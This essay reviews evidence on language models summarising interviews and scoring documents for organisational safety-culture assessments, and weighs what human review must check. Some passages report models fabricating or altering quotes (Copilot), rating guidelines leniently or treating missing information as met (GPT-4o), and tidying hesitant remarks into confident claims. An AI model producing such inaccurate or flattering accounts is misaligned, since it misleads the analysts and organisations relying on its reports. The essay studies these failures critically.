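The figures can't support that conclusion, because the reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked, then added or removed ticks. If two reviewers start from the same list and each changes the themes for a quarter of the responses, with no overlap, each will agree with the tool on 75% of responses but with the other reviewer on only 50%. This would be true however good or bad the tool's original list was. Agreement with the tool also rises whenever a busy reviewer accepts a doubtful theme, and the median review took 19 seconds.

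The team separately tested responses from a website campaign, and the results were weaker. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to 0.86. Incubator for AI calls this encouraging but does not explain the increase. It could have come from a better list of themes or from reviewers who were more willing to accept what was on the screen.

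Scores were similar on two other consultations. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on the Independent Water Commission's call for views, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult scored 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and that reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged.

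The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers two kinds of test of CAT, which the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute. In the blind tests, people analysed the responses without seeing CAT's output, while in the live pilots they corrected that output. Comparing the two helps show how much it matters whether people see the output first.

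| Test of CAT | People's themes that CAT found | F1 for assigning themes |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 75% | 0.75 |
| Live pilot | 90% | 0.93 |

The blind tests and the pilots used different questions, so seeing CAT's output first may explain only part of the gap. The blind figures are still the better guide to how closely a model would match an analyst who did the work herself. But they lack a human benchmark, at least for drawing up themes. The Department for Transport found no published comparison of theme lists that separate human teams had drawn up from the same data, so it is not known whether another team would have found more than 75% of the themes.

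In the blind test of assigning themes, CAT worked from a list that people had written. A model that has to use its own list can do much worse. The Department for Transport describes an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which models both wrote the list and assigned the themes, and the best F1 was 0.45. If a model misses a theme when writing the list, it can't assign that theme to any response. The Dutch study's two-step method has the same weakness. For this reason, the department advises putting human effort into reviewing the list of themes, and treats a formal check of CAT's assignments as optional.

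### Minority views and over-broad claims

When the DWP reviewers disagreed with Consult, they usually thought it had missed a theme. They added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498. Incubator for AI takes this to mean that people are more likely than the tool to include a theme.

These omissions barely affected which themes came out as most common. Themes moved by half a place in the ranking on average, and none moved by more than three. But the team excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question from this test, because a few responses more or less can move a rare theme many places. That is sensible if officials mainly want to know the most common concerns. For a safety assessor, though, a report from one operator in 25 that the night shift bypasses an alarm may be the most important finding, and the ranking test would have excluded it.

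*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) directly tests whether summaries neglect minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise the opinions. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

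People who thought their view differed from most Americans' got lower scores than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software was used to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Splitting the opinions at random instead reduced the gap to 0.001 or 0.002.

The gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model's ratings have a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings. The researchers compared models only with one another, and human summarisers may also neglect minority views. Many people who considered themselves in the minority wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the researchers think this made their views easier to overlook. A worker who is nervous about criticising a supervisor may well talk the same way in an interview.

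Summaries can also contain claims that are broader than the evidence for them. In an example Steijn and colleagues give from the merged report, o1 wrote under leadership that management supports safety in both words and actions, and cited interviews 1, 2 and 5. The citation makes the claim traceable, and the wording mentions "multiple interviews", but the label above it refers simply to clear support from top management. Only three of the seven interviews are cited, and the other four people may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed it. At the 400-person site, "Supervisors stop unsafe work (interviews 2, 5, 9)" has the same problem. "Three of the 12 people interviewed described supervisors stopping unsafe work" would be a safer claim.

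Models may also favour some kinds of content over others. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that models and people wrote on proposed US regulations. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and 0.8% of the models' claims came from personal experience. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because the models were writing their own comments rather than summarising other people's. Still, it suggests checking whether a draft has kept people's accounts of what happened to them or replaced them with remarks about policies and processes.

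These studies tested models such as o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and newer ones may do better. But a better model would not fix a test in which the reviewers see its answers first, or show an analyst whether a point she left out of her notes was important.

### Models as scorers

Medical researchers have compared human and model scores for the quality of clinical guidelines, the documents that advise doctors on treatment. They often use AGREE II, a standard instrument with 23 items in six domains. The items include whether the guideline's developers consulted the people it affects and whether its recommendations are clear. Appraisers rate each item from 1 to 7, and the ratings for each domain are converted to a score from 0 to 100%.

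*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of automation in guideline work. Only two compared AGREE II scores from a language model with those from people, and in both, GPT-4o gave higher scores on average. Wan and colleagues found gaps of 22 to 60 percentage points across the six domains in 54 documents on day surgery.

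The other study, *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gap. GPT-4o scored 28 guidelines on monitoring drug levels in patients four times each, and its scores averaged 12.5% higher than the published human scores. The difference depended heavily on the domain. On average, the model scored 0.2% lower than the human appraisers for clarity of presentation but 22.3% higher for stakeholder involvement.

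Readers can judge a guideline's clarity from its text, but they can judge stakeholder involvement only if the guideline describes whom its developers consulted. Altammami and colleagues report that where such details were missing, models tended to treat the requirement as met. They also suggest that GPT-4o may respond more to form than to substance, because it rated guidelines about 25% more generously than people did on a checklist of what guidelines should report.

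The differences that Wang and colleagues found between model and human scores varied widely, so an organisation could not correct the model's scores simply by subtracting the average difference of 12.5%. The 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of individual differences, ran from 30.6% below the human score to 55.5% above it. The model also scored high-quality guidelines slightly higher than the human appraisers did and weaker ones lower, so a single correction would move some scores further from the human ones.

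Clearer criteria seem to bring model ratings closer to those of experts. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a workbook for AGREE II that describes high, low and very low performance on each item, with examples. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical scores and values near 0 mean little or no agreement. With the workbook, agreement with the human experts rose from 0.613 to 0.709 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.629 to 0.687 for OpenAI's o1-mini.

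The human experts improved far more. Agreement among them ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 across domains before they had the workbook, and from 0.84 to 0.92 afterwards. Some of this gain may come from practice, since they had already scored the guidelines in earlier rounds. When experts disagree as much as these did at first, comparing a model's score with a single expert's provides little evidence about which is right.

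In organisations, the closest parallel is an assessor scoring documents, such as a site's safety procedures or a programme's governance plans. A model that scores documents on their form, or treats whatever they omit as being in order, would overrate a site with well-written procedures that nobody follows. This is a good reason to expect models to be lenient when reviewing documents, though the evidence comes from one model, GPT-4o, and one kind of document.

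The parallel is much weaker for a safety-culture rating based on interviews, which Steijn and colleagues plan to have the model assign. Interviewees complain and contradict each other, while a guideline presents one polished account. A model might rate interviews leniently too, or it might give a site a lower rating because its staff talk openly about problems. The Dutch study can't show which is the case, because it gives o1's totals for the main firm (62 strengths and 52 weaknesses) but not the interviewers' own.

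If the medical result carried over to a ladder from 1 to 5, the model would overestimate by half a step (12.5%) on average, with limits of agreement from about 1.2 steps too low to 2.2 steps too high. It could then place a site at 4 that experienced assessors would place at 2.

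## Interpretation that depends on knowing the organisation

A model's summary of 12 interviews can be accurate and still mislead the analyst about the site. For instance, if managers told staff beforehand what to say, the summary will repeat it. Noticing this requires contextual interpretation, in which someone works out what a statement or event means in a particular organisation, using knowledge that is not in the material given to the model.

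Which interpretations depend on a person's knowledge of the organisation varies with what the model is given. An analyst may know that the site lost its safety manager last spring, but once she types this into the prompt, the model can use it too. The case for human review assumes that part of the work needs knowledge the model lacks, and this assumption is only as strong as the difficulty of passing that knowledge on. Some of it is easy to write down, but some reaches only a person who is there or whom people trust. Some decisions also need a person with the standing to make them, however much information the model has.

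### One sentence from seven interviews

Suppose seven of the 12 interviewees at the 400-person site say, in nearly the same words, "we always report near misses" (events that could have hurt someone but did not). The model writes "Staff always report near misses" and cites the seven interviews. All seven citations are correct, so a reviewer who checks the claim against the transcripts will approve it.

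The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein distinguished an organisation's espoused values, which its members say they hold, from its underlying assumptions, which they take so much for granted that they rarely mention them. Reporting near misses is clearly an espoused value at this site, but workers could say the same sentence under different underlying assumptions. They might take reporting so much for granted that it would not occur to anyone to keep quiet, or they might assume that a sensible worker reports what the supervisor saw and quietly fixes the rest.

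When seven interviewees say the same thing, the strength of the evidence depends on how they came to say it. Suppose an interviewee is twice as likely to say it at a site where people report near misses as at one where they don't. If the seven spoke independently, their answers multiply the odds that people at the site report near misses by 2⁷, or 128. If they all learned the sentence at one briefing, their answers count as one piece of evidence and multiply the odds by only 2. Starting from even odds, the first case gives 99% confidence and the second gives 67%. If managers at sites with poor reporting are the ones who hold such briefings, the matching words are a reason to doubt that people report near misses.

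A model with all 12 transcripts could point out the matching words, perhaps more reliably than an interviewer who heard them over several days. But it could miss the match if it worked only from summaries, as it did when merging the Dutch interviews. Even if the model flags the match, the analyst still has to explain it, which can involve four kinds of contextual interpretation.

| Kind of interpretation | What the analyst needs to work out about "we always report near misses" |
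|---|---|
| Facts missing from the record | How many near misses the site logged last year, and whether managers briefed staff before the interviews |
| Local usage and irony | Whether "near miss" includes a dropped spanner here, and whether anyone was joking |
| Silence and fear of speaking | Why five people did not say it, and what would happen to someone who contradicted it |
| Weighing of values | How much a gap between words and practice should lower the rating of a site that does other things well |

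### Facts missing from the record

Missing facts are the easiest to supply. The near-miss log will show whether the site's 400 employees filed 300 reports last year or three, and the safety training slides may contain the sentence word for word. Nobody needs to be on site to read either document, and a model could compare them with the interviews. It is harder to realise that the log is worth asking for, because seven confident answers give no hint of a problem. An experienced assessor asks for it out of habit, but an organisation could instruct the model to do the same.

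In *Can AI Replace Consultants?* (2025), Haynes of the consultancy Korn Ferry describes a test of GPT-4o on three parts of the firm's group assessment reports. The model did best at gathering company facts, such as leadership changes and financial results, from online sources. It was weaker at interpreting the assessment results, where its language lacked nuance. Korn Ferry sells assessments by human consultants, and GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the test is weak evidence of what models can do now. Still, it makes sense that a model does better with facts it can look up.

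Consultants had a similar complaint in *Exploring generative AI applications in cultural change consulting, The culture factor case*, a master's thesis from Aalto University. It draws on two rounds of interviews with eight experienced consultants affiliated with The Culture Factor, a culture consultancy. The consultants first discussed AI in general, then evaluated recommendations that Anthropic's model Claude had written for cases from their own experience, using Hofstede's model of organisational culture and Kotter's model of change management. Six of the eight were rather positive. They liked the structure and broad coverage but consistently found the content generic, with too little specific to the organisation or adapted to its culture.

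Claude's advice may have seemed "generic" because Claude can't tailor it, or because Claude had too little information. A consultant who worked on a case will remember far more than any description of it contains, and Claude might have been more specific if it had received her notes and emails. Eight consultants linked to one company also can't show how common their view is. They have some interest in concluding that culture work needs consultants, so their mostly positive verdict is a little more persuasive than their reservations.

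### Local usage and irony

At this site, "near miss" might mean only an event that nearly stopped production. The fitters wouldn't explain this to an interviewer, because they all know it. A glossary would solve the problem, and more transcripts might too, since a model can often infer a word's local meaning from the way many people use it. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a review of 298 reports on youth programmes for several United Nations agencies. The AI traced how the reports used phrases such as "leave no one behind", and the researchers saw that the phrases were used inconsistently and often left undefined. Goh runs AILYZE, which sells AI for this kind of research, but the example is plausible because a model can compare far more documents than a person could keep in mind. If a phrase comes up only once in 12 interviews,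 though, the model has little to compare.

Irony is harder, partly because a transcript leaves out tone. A fitter who laughs and says "oh, we *always* report near misses" probably means the opposite. More material would help here too, since a model that processes the recording might detect the laugh. But to interpret the remark, it might also need information about last year's argument over a report that nobody answered. An analyst in the room can ask the fitter what he means by "always", while a model that processes the transcript later can at best suggest the question for a second visit.

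In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), De Paoli mentions a colleague who claimed that language models will never understand sarcasm or irony. He reasonably argues that researchers should test such claims rather than assume them, but his own experiment did not test irony, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim.

A model could still help by marking ambiguous passages, but a small audit suggests that it may not do so by default. In *Auditing genAI reasoning in qualitative analysis*, an undergraduate project at the University of Victoria, Baidwan (2026) gave Google's NotebookLM eight interview transcripts and a sequence of 12 prompts, and logged 20 of its analytic decisions. Baidwan found that when a passage was ambiguous, the tool settled on one reading without showing the alternatives. It also retrieved supporting evidence after it had chosen a label for a passage,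 so the evidence could not have guided the choice. Twenty decisions by one tool are too few to generalise from, and an analyst can ask for the alternatives. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* recommends having the model produce rival readings of the same excerpt and the researcher decide between them.

### Silence and fear of speaking

Five interviewees did not say that the site always reports near misses. The interviewer may have run out of time before reaching the subject, or the interviewees may have disagreed and decided to keep quiet, which a transcript would not show.

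More material can help with this. Comments in an anonymous survey might contradict the seven interviewees. An assessor would wonder about the night shift if every report in a log came from the day shift. Some workers may be more open on an anonymous form, or even with a chatbot, than with a stranger their employer has hired. An assessor who arrives and eats lunch with the site manager could well make people more guarded.

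Some information reaches an assessor only because people trust her or because she is there to see it. A fitter whose confidence she kept last year may wait until the recorder is off to tell her that he lost his overtime after filing a report. She may also see a conversation stop when a supervisor walks in. The model can use this information once she writes it down. If she promised the fitter not to write his story down, she can't properly give it to the model, though she can ask for the overtime records without saying why.

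For similar reasons, Steijn and colleagues advise interviewers to keep taking notes, mainly on important or remarkable statements, even when a model will summarise the recordings. They also recommend generating the model's report soon after the interviews, while the interviewers still remember them. An organisation that hands the transcripts to an analyst who never met the interviewees loses much of this benefit, even though a person still reviews the report.

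### The weighing of values in a verdict

Suppose the analyst now knows that the site logged three near misses last year and that managers held a briefing. The site also has excellent maintenance and has had no serious injury in ten years. Two assessors could agree on these facts but disagree about whether to score the site 2 or 3, because one thinks openness about small failures matters more than a good injury record.

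More facts won't necessarily resolve this. The organisation could write down a weight for each element, and a model could apply the weights consistently, perhaps more consistently than people would. Someone would still have to choose the weights and decide whether to follow them when they produce a rating that seems plainly wrong. That person needs the standing to decide for the organisation and to defend the decision to the people at the site. A model doesn't have that standing, even if it can argue well for a rating of 2 or 3.

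### Organisational causes treated as personal ones

An interpretation can also go wrong even when all the important facts are available. If fitters don't report near misses for fear of losing overtime, a course on speaking up will achieve little because it treats an organisational cause as a personal shortcoming.

Psychosocial risks are features of work that can harm people's mental health, such as excessive workload or uncertainty during a reorganisation. When an AI assistant explains these risks, it can shift the explanation towards resilience, coping or attitude and play down what managers or the structure of the work contributed. Çögenli (2026), in *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, calls this "individualization drift", includes it in a benchmark for AI assistants, and warns organisations to be cautious when it occurs.

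The benchmark used five assistants in March 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Each worked through four written scenarios three times, which gave 60 conversations. In every conversation, the assistant had to:

- identify the risks and distinguish them from their consequences
- describe the problem at the individual, managerial and organisational levels
- propose preventive action
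- state the limits of its assessment and what someone would need to verify

Two raters scored each of the 240 answers from 1 to 3 and sorted the conversations into three bands. In the final count, 36 conversations offered usable support, 23 were mixed or partly usable, and one was problematic. All the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations were in the top band. All the DeepSeek conversations and 11 of the 12 from Le Chat were in the middle one.

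These results are better than the warning might suggest, but the prompts helped. They described the assistant as supporting an occupational safety specialist and gave the aim as an organisationally oriented intervention. The second task also included an explicit instruction not to reduce the problem to the individual level. A manager who types "my team keeps making mistakes, what should I do?" gives no such instruction. The benchmark therefore shows that several assistants can keep considering organisational causes when instructed to. Çögenli doesn't report how often the drift occurred, or test whether it becomes more common without the instruction.

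The ratings are also rather uncertain. The two raters gave the same score to 64% of the answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.47), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They put 24 conversations in different bands, and Çögenli alone decided the final band for each. The 24 included all 12 Gemini conversations, so a third of the 36 conversations in the top band are there because of one person's decision.

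The benchmark did not test whether an assistant can discover missing context, because each scenario was a fixed written case. If an assistant asked a clarifying question, the researcher logged it but did not answer it. An analyst at the 400-person site would have to ask such questions and find someone willing to answer them. She could also make the mistake Çögenli warns about, especially if her client designed the overtime rules.

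### The dispute among qualitative researchers

Qualitative researchers disagree about whether a model should interpret interviews and other texts at all. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* (*Organizational Research Methods*), Nguyen and Welch (2026) argue that interpreting meaning is an inherently human capability. They think uncritical use of generative AI would bring unacceptable epistemic risks into management research, meaning that its findings might not count as knowledge.

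They also object to the idea that better prompts are the answer. In a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes in *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*, they say this idea implies that poor results come from users' lack of skill and not from the technology's limits. The near-miss example partly supports them, because an analyst who doesn't know about the briefing can't mention it in her prompt, however skilled she is.

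*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is a statement supported by 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries. In reflexive research, researchers examine how their own position and assumptions shape their interpretation. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) summarises the statement's three grounds: generative AI predicts text statistically, so it can't make meaning or be reflexive; qualitative research is a distinctly human practice, carried out by people to understand people; and the AI industry harms the environment and exploits workers in the Global South. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that the benefits do not justify the risks, and its advice is for qualitative research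 in general.

How far these objections apply to an organisational assessment depends on the kind of analysis. Karhu and colleagues use an older distinction between "small-q" and "Big Q" research. Small-q researchers want consistent, replicable findings and try to reduce their own bias, while Big Q researchers treat their subjectivity as a resource. The 2025 statement is about Big Q research. Karhu and colleagues think generative AI can be useful in small-q work, where researchers can measure how well coders agree. They advise against using it for Big Q analysis unless the researcher is an expert in the philosophy of science, qualitative research and generative AI.

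An assessment combines small-q and Big Q work. Sorting 12 interviews under fixed themes is small-q, so the methodological objections have little force there. Working out why seven people used the same sentence is closer to Big Q, because the assessor's unease on hearing it for the fourth time is part of her evidence. But a regulator that compares sites also needs ratings that don't depend on who did the assessment, so it can't treat subjectivity purely as a resource. The environmental and labour objections apply to both kinds of work, however good the model is.

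In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, some of the same critics (Jowsey, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gave Microsoft Copilot five open datasets and compared its analyses with the original researchers'. One dataset contained interviews and focus groups with 12 parents and 21 practitioners about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot produced eight themes about the parents and none about the practitioners. It fabricated seven of the eight quotes it gave and altered the other.

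De Paoli repeated the analysis of that dataset with GPT-4o. The critics had given Copilot all the material and all the steps of the analysis in one prompt. De Paoli had GPT-4o process one interview at a time and carried out the steps separately. This produced themes for both groups. He sampled 21 quotes and traced them all to the data, although GPT-4o had dropped words from four. He used a different model more than a year later, so the improvement may not be entirely due to his method. Still, the result is good evidence that the critics' test is a poor measure of what a careful user could achieve.

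De Paoli's study is weaker evidence that GPT-4o interpreted the interviews well. He matched its themes to the original ones himself, mostly from their labels. When he analysed parents and practitioners separately, he found no match for the original theme about the impact of trauma, which appeared only when he analysed both groups together. In one quote, a practitioner broke off mid-sentence and GPT-4o joined the pieces into a smooth statement. De Paoli compares this to the tightening researchers do when they write up results, and the meaning survived. But in a safety interview, if a model tidied "we always report, well, I mean, we're supposed to" into "we always report", it would remove the hint that staff don't always report.

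De Paoli argues that the useful question is whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He doubts that his own analysis with a model was better than the original. This question is more practical than asking whether a machine understands, but answering it requires a good human analysis for comparison. If the human analyst also missed the briefing, both analyses would conclude that staff always report near misses, and their shared mistake would look like a success.

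Other replies object to the blanket ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that the ban could stop methods from developing and isolate qualitative researchers from changes elsewhere. Karhu and colleagues note that Friese represents a start-up that develops AI for this kind of analysis. They also cite Nguyen and Welch's finding that most claims about AI's benefits come from software companies or early adopters without qualitative expertise. Critics of AI have interests too, since many have built careers on doing this work by hand.

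Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the critics' concerns about meaning-making, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify rejecting all use. She proposes distinguishing AI-led analysis from human-led practices and asking who has epistemic authority, meaning whose judgement determines what counts as a finding. *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* similarly separates amplifying an analyst's abilities from substituting for them. For an assessment, asking whose judgement determined a finding is more useful than asking whether a model can make meaning, because the organisation can establish whether the analyst decided what the seven sentences meant or accepted the model's version.

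### Bias, loyalty and selective memory

Knowing the organisation doesn't help if the analyst uses that knowledge badly. She may have known the site manager for ten years and believe the seven interviewees because she trusts him. She may have designed the near-miss scheme herself. If she is an employee, the manager may influence her promotion, and if she is a consultant, he may decide whether to hire her again. She may remember one fitter's vivid story and forget six dull interviews that contradict it.

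These biases are hard for anyone else to detect, because a reader can check a citation but has little way to check an analyst's claim to know the site. A model has no friends there or contract to renew that might bias it. Goh cites a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's group discussions. It warns that human analysts of long texts suffer from fatigue, overload and selective attention. The AI agreed with the experts 96% of the time. In one disagreement, it counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The experts had dismissed the anecdote, and had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh concludes that AI can make researchers more reflexive without being reflexive itself.

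Despite Goh's commercial interest, this is a serious objection. A model can flag that the analyst ignored interview 7 without understanding the site. But models can also be selective. Jowsey, Campbell and colleagues reported that Copilot took most of its themes and quotes from the first two or three pages of text. Recognising reasoning in a classroom transcript also requires less local knowledge than judging whether a workforce is afraid. However, none of these studies shows that human assessors are good at judging workforce fear either. Analysts plausibly have valuable contextual knowledge, but the evidence for this consists largely of their own opinions.

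The analyst should have to justify her contextual knowledge when she uses it to overrule the model. "The site logged three near misses last year, and the training slides contain this sentence" is a reason a colleague can check. Her unease about the matching answers justifies asking for the log, but it isn't yet a finding. The fitter's confidential story is more difficult, because she can't disclose it and may be right to believe it. She can look for other evidence of the same problem, and if she finds none, she should draw her conclusions more cautiously. A second assessor with no ties to the site could also tell her whether her loyalties have affected her reading.

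### Whether a model should assign the culture score

Steijn and colleagues plan to have the model base its 1-to-5 culture score on the generated reports. There are good reasons to try this. A model has no stake in the result and could apply the same description of each step to every site. Human assessors may each apply the ladder differently, and an organisation that wants to know whether it has improved needs a score that doesn't change with the assessor.

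The main problem is that the model would base the culture score on a generated report. The report would consist mostly of espoused values, because the Dutch method tells the model to leave out interpretation, but a culture score is supposed to reflect how people really treat risk. At the 400-person site, the report would contain the claim that staff always report near misses, with seven correct citations. A model could reasonably treat this as evidence for a high score, and the site would then score better because it had rehearsed its staff.

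Giving the model the transcripts, the near-miss log, the survey comments and the interviewers' notes would reduce this problem considerably. It could then detect that seven people used the same words and that the log contained only three reports. It still wouldn't have what the fitter said in confidence, and someone would still have to decide how much the gap between words and practice should count. A human scorer who read only the generated report would be no better placed than the model, so this argument supports using a scorer who has been to the site and seen the evidence.

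For now, the model should not assign the score that goes into the report. It could provide a separate score for comparison once the analyst has recorded her own score and reasons. If she gives the site a 2 and the model gives it a 4, they may have relied on different evidence, and she can find out what evidence each used. If both give it a 4, the agreement should reassure her only a little, because the same rehearsed answers may have misled them both.

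Better evidence could change this conclusion. Researchers could collect scores from models and assessors at many sites, then test which better predicted outcomes neither had seen, such as the findings of unannounced inspections over the next two years. If the models' scores were more accurate, it would be hard to justify preferring the assessors' knowledge of the site, at least for predicting those outcomes.

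## What human review has to check, and when checking is worth its cost

An analyst who rates the site herself still has to decide how far to trust the draft she bases the rating on. Reviewing the draft means checking whether the transcripts support each claim, whether anything important is missing, whether the inferences are sound, and whether the verdict is fair. These four checks need different materials and very different amounts of time.

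### The four checks

For the support check, the analyst needs each claim and the passages it cites. To check "Supervisors stop unsafe work (interviews 2, 5, 9)", she reads the cited passages in the three transcripts and decides whether they justify the claim as worded. A colleague who has never been to the site could do this. But a claim that something is absent, such as "Nobody raised concerns about fatigue", has no passage to cite, so she can confirm it only by reading all 12 transcripts.

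The check for omissions has to start from the transcripts. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves "no output span to inspect". If the draft leaves out the fitter's story from interview 7, every remaining sentence can still be correct and properly cited.

An experienced reader can sometimes tell that a kind of information is missing. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI-generated discharge summary that listed the patient's medications but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers. The clinician noticed because such summaries should give reasons, but a reviewer could find those reasons only in the source records. Similarly, an assessor would notice if a safety report had nothing on maintenance, but not if it left out one fitter's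 account.

She also needs a standard for what is important, since any summary leaves most things out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of models grade how serious it would be for a clinical note to omit or misstate certain details. Without a written standard, two models agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). With one, kappa was 0.66, although that result came from a different pair of models grading different details. An assessment team could write down, for instance, that any account of a bypassed alarm is important, however few people mention it.

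In the inference check, the analyst asks whether the draft's conclusions follow from its claims. A draft might go from "staff report near misses" to "the site learns from its incidents". The transcripts could support the first claim while the conclusion is wrong, because a site can log near misses and never act on them. The analyst needs to see which claims each conclusion rests on and know enough about the site to think of other explanations. A support check will also flag reasonable inferences, such as the two untraceable claims in the Dutch report. The analyst can fix this by labelling them as the assessors' conclusions or cutting them.

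In the verdict check, the analyst judges whether the rating is fair, meaning that another site with the same evidence would get the same rating. This requires the rating criteria, all the important findings and preferably the ratings of comparable sites. The analyst also needs the authority to change the rating.

For all four checks, the number of errors she finds will depend on how strict she is. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this on clinical notes that three commercial AI products had written. A model reviewed the same possible errors twice, with only its instructions changed. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions to reject a suspected error wherever it could defend the note, and 79.0% under lenient instructions. Human reviewers may not vary as much, but an error count means little unless the organisation has also written down what counts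 as an error.

### The argument that checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review is incoherent as a safeguard for many of the tasks organisations now give language models. They are University of Leeds researchers writing about policing, and their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Their argument applies to summaries and syntheses in general, so it also covers organisational assessments.

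They begin with narrow AI, meaning tools built for a single task, such as estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. A person who reviews a risk score doesn't check the tool's workings. She adds information the tool didn't have and decides whether the score makes sense in context. They think this division of labour collapses when a model writes the analysis itself, for the following reasons:

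1. The model's output is an extended analysis of the kind the analyst would otherwise have written.
2. To identify an error in it, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
3. If she already knows the correct analysis, the model's contribution is redundant.
4. If she has to work it out, she repeats the work that the model was supposed to save.

They conclude that an organisation can't have both the productivity of automated analysis and the safety of human judgement over it.

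The premise that the output is an extended analysis is true of a merged report in continuous prose. It is less true of 120 separate claims with interview numbers, which a reviewer can check one at a time. The format affects how much work a reviewer has to do to find the model's faults, even though Relins and Birks, who would say it makes no difference, are right that a general-purpose model keeps those faults however narrow the tool built around it looks.

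A reviewer can do the support check without knowing or deriving the correct analysis, so the most important premise, that she must do one or the other, is false for this check. Someone had to go through 12 transcripts and notice that three people described the same thing before writing "Supervisors stop unsafe work". Checking that claim is much less work, because the analyst reads only three passages and needs no view of her own about the site's supervisors.

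Checking for omissions largely means redoing the analysis. The analyst can confirm that someone said something by finding one passage, but to confirm that the draft omits nothing important she has to know what is in all the transcripts. Checking a verdict also means redoing the analysis, because she can't judge whether a rating of 3 is fair without weighing the findings, as an assessor does to arrive at a rating. For inferences, she may have to redo only part of it. She can spot a bad step in an argument without building her own, but she may need her own analysis to see that a different explanation fits better.

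Relins and Birks also give a good reason not to rely on the support check alone. In an open-ended analysis, they write, "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". They cite a study in which code written by models passed automatic tests but was often still unfit for use. An organisation that only traces all 120 claims has done the easy part of the checking, and the analysis as a whole could still mislead.

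The weakest premise is that a knowledgeable reviewer makes the model redundant. An analyst may know what 12 people told her and still need days to write it up. Her knowledge may also be wrong in places, and comparing it with a draft is then useful. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated summaries of simulated patient records identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones.

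A reviewer can repeat some of the work without repeating all of it. She could reread the transcripts without rewriting the report, and fully reanalyse three of the 12. Relins and Birks say that the promised automation is achievable only "to the extent that human oversight is relaxed". This describes a trade-off between automation and oversight, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are incompatible. An organisation may still be able to get adequate review and save time, depending on how long each check takes.

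### Working out the break-even

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use language models regularly, concludes that a model saves time only where prompting, verifying and repairing cost less than the workflow it replaced. For an assessment report, this becomes:

time saved = manual time − (drafting time + claims × time per check + time for the omission check)

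The rating doesn't appear in the formula because the analyst decides it herself with or without a model, and it should take her about as long either way.

The hours below are invented for the 400-person site. Working by hand, the analyst spends two hours reading and making notes on each of the 12 transcripts, then 16 hours merging the notes and writing, or 40 hours in total. With the model, she spends four hours preparing the transcripts, running the model and repairing the draft. For the omission check, she reads each transcript once, which takes about an hour per transcript.

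If a claim cites its passages, she needs four minutes to check it. That allows two minutes for each supporting claim, because each claim that Steijn and colleagues traced rested on about two claims in the interview summaries. The four minutes are also in line with *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people took an average of 2.5 minutes to check a factual claim against ten retrieved paragraphs. If a claim has no citations, she needs 15 minutes to search the transcripts for support.

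| Illustrative hours | Claims cite their passages | Claims have no citations |
|---|---|---|
| Manual analysis | 40 | 40 |
| Drafting with the model | 4 | 4 |
| Checking 120 claims | 8 | 30 |
| Omission check | 12 | 12 |
| Time saved | 16 | −6 |

The model saves the analyst 16 hours if it provides citations, but adds six hours of work if it doesn't. She breaks even when checking takes an average of 12 minutes per claim. The second column somewhat overstates the checking time, because an analyst who reads every transcript for omissions will find support for many claims along the way. If this brought the average down to eight minutes, she would save eight hours even without citations.

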